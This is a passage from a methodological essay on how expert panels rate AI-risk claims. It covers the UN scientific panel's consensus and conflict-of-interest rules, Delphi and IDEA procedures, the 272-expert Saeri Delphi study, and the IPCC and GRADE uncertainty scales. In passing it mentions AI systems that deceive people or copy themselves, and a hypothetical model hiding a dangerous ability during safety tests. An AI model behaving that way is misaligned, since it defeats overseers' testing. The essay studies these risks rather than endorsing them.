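The UN's experts had much less time. They first met in March 2026 and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel's 40 members, including its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, are collectively responsible for the report. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content. According to the UN, the findings do not need its approval.

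The panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members also affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". It is unclear whether "unilateral" here means "unanimous", in which case some members may reject the findings outright, or "unqualified", in which case every member accepts them with reservations.

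Even on the more charitable reading, the rule doesn't establish how much support any single finding has. If each of the 40 members rejects ten of a report's 100 findings, there are 400 rejections in all. If these are spread evenly, each finding has four rejections and 90% support. But if they are concentrated, as many as 19 findings could each be rejected by a majority of 21 or more. In both cases each member agrees with 90% of the report and can truthfully affirm broad agreement. A working panel would probably notice and cut a finding that most of its members rejected, but a reader cannot tell a finding that all 40 accept from one that 22 accept.

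Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus and its rule for handling minority positions. Part of the difficulty is that the panel had to write its own rules. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and passed a vague resolution instead, whereas the IPCC's member states settle its procedures in a plenary meeting. The panel also had only three months to design a procedure and write a report with it.

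The Singapore Consensus of 2025 raises the problem in a milder form, because being named on a research agenda commits a researcher to much less than being named on a forecast. The document came out of a conference that April, where researchers from universities and AI companies in several countries discussed priorities for AI safety research.

### When panels share members

When two reports reach similar conclusions, how much evidence the second adds depends on how independent its authors' judgement is from that of the first report's authors. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of that report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites an earlier update to the report among its sources. Three people can't determine the conclusions of a 40-member panel, but Bengio has a chair's role in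 both groups.

In *One Expert, Many Seats*, a post on his personal blog, Kahl (2026) lists Bengio's other roles, including a seat on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and one on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. As chair of the international report, Bengio had authority over its scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. Kahl suggests that recognition may attract further recognition, so that later appointments partly reflect earlier ones. He admits this is speculative, because the bodies would have made the same appointments if each had judged Bengio the best candidate.

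An organiser of a new panel can easily publish which members worked on earlier reports about the same claims and compare their ratings with those of the newcomers. If the two groups agree, the overlap with earlier reports matters less.

### Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they could gain or lose from what the panel concludes. The conflict can do damage even if it doesn't affect their judgement. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent its panel was.

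The UN panel faced questions about funding from the start. When Guterres presented his 40 candidates in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the General Assembly had asked him to support the panel within existing resources, at a time when the UN was running out of cash. Guterres replied, according to the UN transcript, that he had no doubt funding would be found. The preliminary report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, and in it the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them.

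Tucker and colleagues object that the report does not give the amount of support, its conditions, or how it is split between money and in-kind help. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests in the report. They do not treat this as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They disclose an interest of their own, since one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

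In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such a tie is less direct than a salary or shares from an AI company, because it runs through a donor. How much it matters depends on whether the donor still stands to profit from the company and whether the expert relies on the donor for future grants. To judge this, readers need details that a general assurance of independence does not provide.

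The UN did have safeguards. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. According to Kahl, the UN also assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where needed, including recusal from decisions. However, outsiders have to take most of this on trust. When the panel's report came out, the United Nations (2026) described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution" because they serve in a personal capacity, but people who serve in a personal capacity still have employers.

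Other bodies vary in how much they reveal about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. In June 2026, the European Commission announced the 60 members of the panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. Each member draws up a public declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's regulation (European Union, 2025) requires experts to declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including those of close family members, and to update the declaration whenever their circumstances change.

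Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and a system that checks decisions one at a time can miss several small conflicts. Kahl gives the example of LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, which received a grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project while Bengio was on the project's advisory board. British ministers told Parliament that the board has no role in choosing which applications to fund, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Kahl stresses that he is asking about the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. He thinks each institution should consider an expert's other roles when they are relevant to the work it assigns.

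### Should laboratory employees rate the claims?

According to Oweke, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. The panel includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The best reason to include company researchers is that they have seen evidence others have not. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A panel rating claims about novices and language models would want to question the people who ran those tests. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific consensus bodies bring in private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with a link to industry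 would also greatly shrink the pool of experts, since companies fund so much AI research.

However, an employee may be forbidden to mention a result that informed their rating, so the panel receives the rating without the reason for it. An employee may also hesitate to contradict the company in public. Oweke notes that some firms represented on the UN panel have been accused of suppressing unfavorable research by their own staff. Organisers cannot simply correct for the bias, because its direction is uncertain. A company gains if regulators believe its models are safe, but it may also gain if investors believe the models are immensely powerful.

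Many rules written for such panels would exclude company employees. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN's expert committee consist of people with no direct ties to industry or government. The European Union (2025) regulation calls for experts independent of any provider of AI systems. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties went further in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, arguing that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Taken literally, that standard might also exclude the many AI academics who have received grants or free computing time from a company.

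A panel needs evidence from company employees more than it needs their votes, though both sides tend to treat membership as all or nothing. The NIH's conferences separated giving evidence from voting, and the International AI Safety Report has a similar division. Its 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, while none of its listed writers gives an AI developer as their affiliation. The drawback is that company witnesses choose what to reveal. Organisers can limit this by asking each company the same written questions and publishing which ones it declined to answer.

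If organisers want company employees to rate claims, they can publish every result with and without those employees' ratings. Suppose a panel of 20 includes four employees, all of whom reject a claim that 13 of the other 16 accept. Support is 65% with the employees and 81% without them, so under a 75% threshold the four decide the outcome. The preregistered plan should state which figure will be compared with the threshold.

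Experts can also have non-financial interests. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its prominent members, though they do not question those members' integrity. A researcher who has spent ten years warning of catastrophe or dismissing the idea has a reputation at stake in the rating. Excluding such people would leave few experts, so it is better to recruit from both camps and state which camp each member belongs to.

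### A model set of author tiers

In a procedure that rates each claim separately, panel members need to vouch only for their own ratings. If they also become general co-authors, as some did in the 272-expert study by Saeri and colleagues, they are normally responsible for the text as well. The table below therefore separates the roles of panel member and co-author. It also includes a review editor, a role taken from the IPCC, and lists company employees as witnesses. Anyone may hold two roles if the report lists both, except the review editor, who should hold no other.

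| Role | What the person read | What they endorse | How they may dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | The whole report, all ratings and all comments | The text reports the ratings accurately, and the organisers followed the plan or disclosed each departure from it | A signed note at the front of the report |
| Section author | Their own section, the evidence behind it and the summary | Their section describes the evidence and the ratings fairly | A signed note beside the passage, or removal of their name from the section |
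| Panel member | Every claim they rated, with its definitions and evidence | Their own ratings and reasons, and nothing else in the report | A low rating with reasons, and a minority statement written alone or with others |
| Contributor | The passage that uses their material | The accuracy of the material they supplied | A request for correction, which the report prints if the authors refuse it |
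| Witness, including company employees | The questions put to them and the passages that describe their answers | The truth of their answers, with a list of the questions they declined | A written reply in an appendix |
| Reviewer | The full draft or the sections named beside their name | Nothing in the report | Comments that appear online with the authors' replies |
| Review editor | The draft, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies | The authors dealt properly with every substantive comment | A separate report that lists the comments they neglected |
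| Sponsor or nominating government | The plan, and the final report on publication | Support for the procedure, without a position on any finding | A public statement, with no power to change the text |

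## Running the rating rounds

After registering the plan and choosing the panel, the organisers can start collecting ratings, but they must control what the experts learn about each other's views, and when. Without any exchange of reasons, the procedure is just a survey, but if the experts argue before each has formed a view alone, the first confident speaker may sway the others. Delphi and its main alternatives therefore start with private judgement and then have the experts exchange views in different ways.

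### A Delphi procedure, round by round

Suppose a panel of 20 is using a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 9 (certainly true) to rate the claim that access to mid-2025 language models makes novices more likely to complete a typical laboratory task. In the first round, each member reads the definitions and the evidence, enters a rating alone and writes a few sentences explaining it. These explanations let members see in later rounds the reasons for each rating as well as how popular it was.

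The organisers then send each member the group's ratings, the member's own rating and the reasons other people gave, with names removed. The organisers know who wrote what, so they can follow each person's ratings across rounds. The members don't, so they have to judge a famous professor's argument on its merits. Anonymity can be less effective in a small field, because colleagues may recognise one another's favourite arguments.

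Organisers can steer the panel by how they summarise the ratings. If ten members choose 2 and ten choose 8, the median is 5, a rating nobody gave. A member who sees only the median could mistake 5 for the mainstream view and move towards it. A chart of all the ratings would show two camps, and the comments might explain why they differ. One camp may be relying on the trial's main measure and the other on its intermediate steps.

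In the second round, members rate the claim again and may keep their first answer. Some organisers ask anyone whose rating is far from the middle of the group to justify it. That brings out minority arguments, but it also makes dissent more work than giving in. Asking everyone who changes their rating for a reason would balance the effort.

The rounds end when they have reached the maximum number set in the plan or when the ratings stop changing. Ratings can stabilise without the panel agreeing. If the panel still splits ten to ten after a third round, and the members have read each other's reasons, the organisers can report a settled disagreement, since further rounds would mostly tire the members.

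### Procedures with discussion

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two private estimates. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) sets out the steps. Each expert first investigates the question alone. If the answer is a quantity, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then the percentage chance that the truth lies between the two limits. Thinking about the extremes first is meant to discourage overconfidence.

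A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates under code names and leads a discussion of why they differ. The experts share evidence and check that they understand the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the estimates with a formula, usually a simple average.

Experts who talk to one another can ask follow-up questions, so they can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes that would take a Delphi panel a whole round. However, conversation weakens anonymity. Code names hide who gave which number, but everyone can hear who is arguing for what, and a junior researcher may be reluctant to contradict a possible future employer.

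The nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, is mainly a way to produce and rank a list. A handful of people sit in a room and silently write down ideas. They take turns reading one out until the facilitator has recorded them all, discuss each idea to clarify it, and then rank the list privately. The group is "nominal" because it is a group in name only during the silent stages. The meeting takes an hour or two, but it can't include many people, and unless it takes place online, it excludes those who can't travel or spare the time.

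An organiser could use all three in one project. A nominal group is a good way to collect candidate claims before anyone drafts the final wording. A Delphi suits a large, scattered panel rating many claims, particularly claims on which members have taken public positions and would be embarrassed to change their minds in front of others. IDEA suits estimating a few quantities that have a true value, such as the share of novices who will complete the core laboratory sequence in a 2030 trial. It would be less suitable for the claim that developers should make their models refuse detailed help with hazardous laboratory work, because there is no true answer for an average of people's values to be close to.

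### The 272-expert study

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study of AI risks in September, October and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. Of those who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% (nine people) worked at leading AI companies.

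The experts rated only risks they claimed to know about. For each, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. They also rated seven types of actor, such as AI developers and members of the public, on five-point scales for their vulnerability to the risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. Finally, they rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy.

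Panel members had a heavy workload. The average member claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, and answering every question on eight risks would have meant entering 304 numbers. To save effort, the organisers pre-filled the later rounds with each person's earlier answers. That probably kept some people from dropping out, but it also means an unchanged rating could reflect either conviction or fatigue.

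Between rounds, the experts received charts of the group's ratings, other members' anonymized comments, and summaries of those comments. A language model wrote at least one of the severity summaries, with the original comments available underneath for checking. The published comments show that some members read one another closely. One objected to colleagues who blamed developers for biased AI, comparing them to people who would hold a knife maker responsible for stabbings. Another complained that colleagues treated users as innocent bystanders to toxic content, when users often prompt the AI to produce it.

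Other comments exposed misunderstandings. One expert asked for a new actor type for people denied a bank loan because of a biased system. The survey already had a category for them, "affected stakeholder", so a reminder of the definitions might have removed the apparent disagreement.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues do not report in their main text how much the ratings changed between rounds, so readers of the paper can't tell what the second and third rounds contributed. Other researchers may be able to work out the changes from the public data.

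#### What counted as consensus

For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a large enough share were exactly on it. The required share is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement, so a rating with 55% of answers on the median could pass only under the supplement's rule.

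The panel agreed most about the extremes. When an actor's median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule probably accounts for part of this gap. For the median to be at the top of the scale, at least half the panel must choose the top score, which comes close to meeting the rule's second condition. A median in the middle can occur with much less agreement.

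Saeri and colleagues set no consensus rule for severity. They asked for a spread of probabilities so that experts could express uncertainty, and they considered the usual thresholds unsuitable because those are designed for single ratings. This is a good reason not to borrow a standard rule, but they could have written one for a single number, such as each expert's probability of catastrophe. The rule from the psychology panels that required a narrow interquartile range would work for such a number.

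Without a rule, the main severity results are averages, which can hide a split. If 16 of 20 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other four put it at 90%, the average is 19.6%, about the same as if all 20 had said 20%. The published confidence intervals describe how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts. They don't directly show how much the experts disagreed, but they allow a rough estimate. For dangerous capabilities, the average chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, and 120 experts claimed expertise. Those figures imply a standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average, of about 26 percentage points. Because nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide means that many experts were well below the average and a minority far above it. Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge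 sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

#### The main results

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
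|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The order within the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It was at least 5% for every risk.

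The estimates that started high, such as those for competitive dynamics, fell the most. The experts may have thought the risks with high estimates were easier to reduce, or those estimates may only have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish the two explanations. They also kept the description of mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on a number, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a licensing law.

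The panel considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It ranked information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors.

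Saeri and colleagues distinguish rating disagreements about vulnerability, which are mostly about facts that better evidence could settle, from those about responsibility, which are often about values. For instance, experts may disagree about whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what its customers do with them. Another round of feedback is more likely to help with the factual disagreements.

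In a final question, every panel member could choose up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of members, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but only twentieth by average severity. Members may worry more about risks they don't study, or they may care about harms that the severity scale leaves out.

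### Objections to the study

Recruitment may have favored people who were already alarmed. The organizers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Most of the remaining panel members, about 40% of the total, seem to have come through a public self-nomination form and outreach in professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they may choose to rate the risks that worry them most. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, with 34 experts who said they knew about it. The panel was also mostly from Europe and North America (79%).

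Saeri and colleagues concede all of this and add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. They chose specialists anyway, because a generalist would struggle to distinguish 24 technical risks. They report that their figures broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it but justify very different policies.

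The study's two numerical thresholds for catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, are also far apart in severity. In cost-benefit analyses, American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that measure, a million deaths would be a loss of over $10 trillion, more than 100 times the financial threshold. An expert who expects AI to greatly increase losses from online fraud could therefore report a high chance of catastrophe without expecting mass deaths.

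The financial threshold had started even lower, at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey pointed out that this was too low, and estimates already put the annual damage from some of the risks above it. The organisers raised it to $100 billion but left the next level down ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. They defend the scale as the best available for comparing harms as different as deaths and lost privacy, and suggest that improving it would need a separate Delphi study.

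The survey also did not make clear what the experts should compare AI's harms with. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary of the study by one of its leaders, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of each risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if the probabilities would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks but only become associated with them because people use it for almost everything.

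A panel member had raised much the same problem during the study, asking whether harm meant everything that happens when an AI system is in use, or only the difference from a world without it. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate how well certain patients' kidneys work, so those patients miss out on transplants and some die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, the formula may not have caused all of those deaths. Experts who agree on the facts could therefore give very different severity ratings, depending on which definition they use. An organiser who saw such a comment after the first round could fix the definition, but members would then need to rate the question again, since their earlier answers might have relied on a different one.

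The estimates for separate risks also cannot be added up. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the categories overlap and shouldn't be combined into one figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same event. The panel did not estimate this overall probability.

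The researchers are less clear about how far readers can rely on the probabilities. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery describes the results as what experts think deserves attention, not as a claim that the harms will definitely happen. In the paper, the team likewise calls the probabilities a summary of belief and uses 10% only as a reference level. But the team also argues that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and calls for urgent action on that basis. Comparing a probability with a safety limit requires the probability to be at least roughly accurate. The study is better evidence of which risks these specialists take seriously than of whether any risk exceeds such a limit.

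### Do the rounds improve accuracy?

Sackman called Delphi unvalidated. He also argued that anonymity encouraged snap judgements because experts didn't have to answer for their views, and that showing them the group's average pressured them to conform. A panel could then converge without anyone having learned anything. His worry about snap judgements applies with some force to a survey that asks one person for 304 numbers.

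Other researchers found evidence of conformity. In *The Delphi Technique: A Case Study* (1971), Cyphert and Gant describe a panel on the goals of a school of education. They took a statement that the panel had rated below average and falsely reported that it had received a high rating. In the next round, the panel rated it above average. Woudenberg (1991) reviewed the literature in *An evaluation of Delphi* and found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. He concluded that panels reached agreement mainly through pressure to conform to the statistics they were shown.

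Rowe and Wright were more favorable in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They compared Delphi panels with "statistical groups", in which researchers average the answers of people who have no contact with each other. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It also did better than ordinary discussion groups in most of the few studies that compared them, but it had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

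These counts have limitations, most of which Rowe and Wright point out themselves. Many of the experiments used students, often answering general-knowledge questions, and gave them only averages as feedback. The counts also don't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright thought a Delphi with real experts and better feedback might do better than the laboratory versions. That is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a result.

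Conformity alone can't explain an improvement in the median. Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. If each moves halfway to the median of 20%, their answers become 12.5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The panel looks more united, with a range of 27.5 points instead of 55, but its median hasn't changed. The median improves only if the middle expert moves in the right direction or others cross the median in that direction. That could happen if the experts who were most wrong learned something from the others.

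Experiments suggest that showing participants each other's reasons can make their answers more accurate. In *An experiment in Delphi estimation in marketing decision making*, Best (1974) gave some groups only statistics about their answers and gave other groups reasons as well. The groups with reasons were more accurate on one of two questions. In a larger comparison, *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, Rowe and Wright (1996) asked people to forecast political and economic events, then to forecast them again after seeing the group's averages, other people's reasons without the averages, or no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to improve accuracy.

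A panel whose ratings change only a little may therefore have learned more than one that converges quickly. The evidence supports showing experts one another's reasons, but it is much weaker on whether to show them average ratings as well, since averages make it possible to conform. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel both. Their data might show whether members who changed their ratings just moved towards the centre, but not whether they became more accurate, because the outcomes are years away.

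Organisers can build better tests into a new study. They could ask half the panel to rate the claims again without feedback, to see how much people change their minds without it. They could also add a few questions whose answers will be known within months and check whether the third-round ratings were more accurate than those from the first. If they were not, there would be little reason to prefer the final ratings on questions nobody can check yet. In any case, organisers should publish the ratings from every round so readers can see whether a consensus existed at the start or appeared only after the experts had seen the averages.

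### The IDEA protocol in AI risk modelling

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposed using IDEA to estimate the damage that AI could do in specific scenarios. Their paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), develops the method mainly on cyberattacks. They multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They break down the probability of success into the steps an attacker has to complete.

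Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, so 10% of attempts succeed overall. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected damage is $40 million a year. If an AI system raises the first two probabilities to 70% and 60%, the overall success rate rises to 21% and the expected damage rises to $84 million a year.

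Experts estimate the factors that nobody can look up, first for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how the factors would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what AI systems can do. For each factor, they give a most likely value and a range. A computer draws values from these ranges many thousands of times, across factors and experts, to produce a spread of possible damage instead of one figure. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, since few people know both AI and the relevant risk.

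IDEA fits this work because the experts don't need to agree. If one expert puts a step's chance of success at 20% and another at 60%, discussion can reveal whether they had different targets in mind. If they still disagree afterwards, both estimates go into the model and widen the range of its results. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make the sources of disagreement easier to identify. Two experts who differ about whether AI makes cyberattacks "significantly" worse might find that they disagree only about how many new attackers it would attract, which is a much easier question to research.

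Small errors multiply. If experts overestimate the probability of success at each of three steps by 20%, the final damage estimate is 73% too high. Discussion may also spread one expert's error to the rest, and the model can't cover scenarios that nobody thought to include.

Few recorded harms can be traced directly to AI, so there is little data to check the results against. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not claim that their method works for gradual, diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated risks of that kind, but on a scale too coarse to show which step in the reasoning its members disagreed about.

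## Rating confidence and importance separately

Many panels ask members how strongly they agree with a statement and publish one score. A member's score may reflect how well the evidence supports the claim or how much the claim would matter if it were true. Suppose the claim is that an AI system could hide a dangerous ability throughout a developer's safety tests. One member gives it 7 out of 9 because she finds the published experiments convincing. A second thinks the experiments are weak but also gives it 7, because he wants the warning to appear in the report. A third also thinks the experiments are weak and gives it 3. Their scores suggest that the first two agree and the third dissents, even though the second and third have the same opinion of the evidence.

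Asking experts for a probability doesn't show how confident they are in it. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both for a well-tested fair coin and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but they would be very sure of the first figure and would give the second only for lack of a better one. When the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put percentages on catastrophe, they probably gave both kinds of answer, and the averages can't show which was more common.

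### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC rates confidence and likelihood separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scheme for the assessment published in 2013 and 2014.

A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high. It combines these ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. Each team has to explain its choice in the chapter, in what the guidance calls a traceable account.

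Some findings get no confidence level. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report only those two descriptions. If either evidence or agreement, but not both, is at its highest level, they assign a confidence level when they can and otherwise give the two descriptions, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement".

Likelihood has its own scale, for the probability of an event or outcome:

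| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors who have enough information give a numerical range or a full probability distribution instead of one of these terms.

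The authors choose a scale based on how much they know. For example, they might be assessing how AI affects the number of successful cyberattacks. If experts can't tell whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, the authors should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. If experts know the direction of the effect but not its size, the authors can add a confidence level. If the authors can defend a range for the size, they can say how likely the true value is to fall inside it.

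An AI safety panel would do better to publish a probability even when confidence is low, provided the confidence rating appears next to it. Under the rule that authors should state a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, they needn't mention the confidence, but the panel could publish very few probabilities.

The guidance on conditional findings suits AI better. Authors rate the cause and the effect separately, because they may doubt that the cause will happen but be sure of what would follow if it did. For example, a panel could have high confidence that a fully automated research laboratory would speed up AI development, but low confidence that anyone will build one by 2030.

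A panel that copied the scheme would have to change how it handles agreement. IPCC authors use agreement to decide on their confidence, but in the panels described earlier, the organisers calculate agreement from the ratings. If members also raise their own confidence because their colleagues seem to agree, the same agreement is counted twice. Members should therefore rate the evidence as they see it, and the organisers should report the spread of those ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts, to prevent overconfidence in groups.

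The IPCC has no scale for importance, but its authors still have to judge it, because they are supposed to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they included them. Readers can see which findings were included, but not how important the authors thought each one was or which findings they left out.

### GRADE in medicine

In medicine, the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) covers both confidence and importance. An international group of doctors and methodologists began developing it in 2000, and the World Health Organization and many other bodies use it to write treatment guidelines. A guideline panel rates its certainty in the evidence for each outcome, such as deaths or days in hospital, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence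 from observational studies usually starts at low.

The panel then lowers the rating, by one level or sometimes two, for any of five reasons:

- *Risk of bias.* The studies had flaws, such as many dropouts or staff who knew which patients received the treatment.
- *Inconsistency.* Different studies found different effects, and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness.* The patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
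- *Imprecision.* The studies were small, or the confidence interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and none.
- *Publication bias.* Researchers or sponsors have probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

The panel can also raise the rating, mostly for observational studies. It can add one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels for a fivefold change. It can also raise the rating if there is a dose-response relationship, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect, or if the remaining biases would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

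The strength of the recommendation is a separate judgement. A panel recommends for or against a treatment, strongly or weakly, after considering the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and often the cost. A panel may therefore be certain that a blood thinner prevents clots and still recommend it only weakly, because some patients would accept the risk of bleeding and others wouldn't. It may also strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence if the patient would probably die without it.

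GRADE panels also rate the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means critical to the decision, 4 to 6 important but not critical, and 1 to 3 of limited importance. The overall certainty of the evidence is normally the lowest certainty for any critical outcome, so strong evidence about a minor outcome can't make up for weak evidence about a critical one, such as death.

An AI safety panel could use the five reasons for lowering certainty almost unchanged. Evidence from the laboratory trial of novices and language models would start at high certainty because the trial was randomised, then drop at least one level for imprecision. For a claim about later models, it would drop another level for indirectness, so the same data would rightly give that claim a lower rating than one about the models tested.

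The starting levels would transfer less well. Researchers can run thousands of controlled tests on an AI model in an afternoon, which no medical trial can match, but the model may behave differently in real use. Nearly every claim about future systems would also lose one or two levels for indirectness. If most claims end up at low or very low, the scale no longer distinguishes the better-supported ones from the rest. Publishing the reasons for each reduction would help, since a bigger study can fix small samples, but more direct evidence may have to wait for the next model.

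### How readers interpret words of uncertainty

Readers have to understand whatever scale a panel uses. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. The participants read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, they estimated the probability its authors intended and the lowest and highest values those authors might have meant.

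One group of participants saw only the words. A second group could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range in the sentence itself, either the official range or a narrower one of 5 or 10 percentage points. The table below compares the median estimates of the first two groups with those of the other two.

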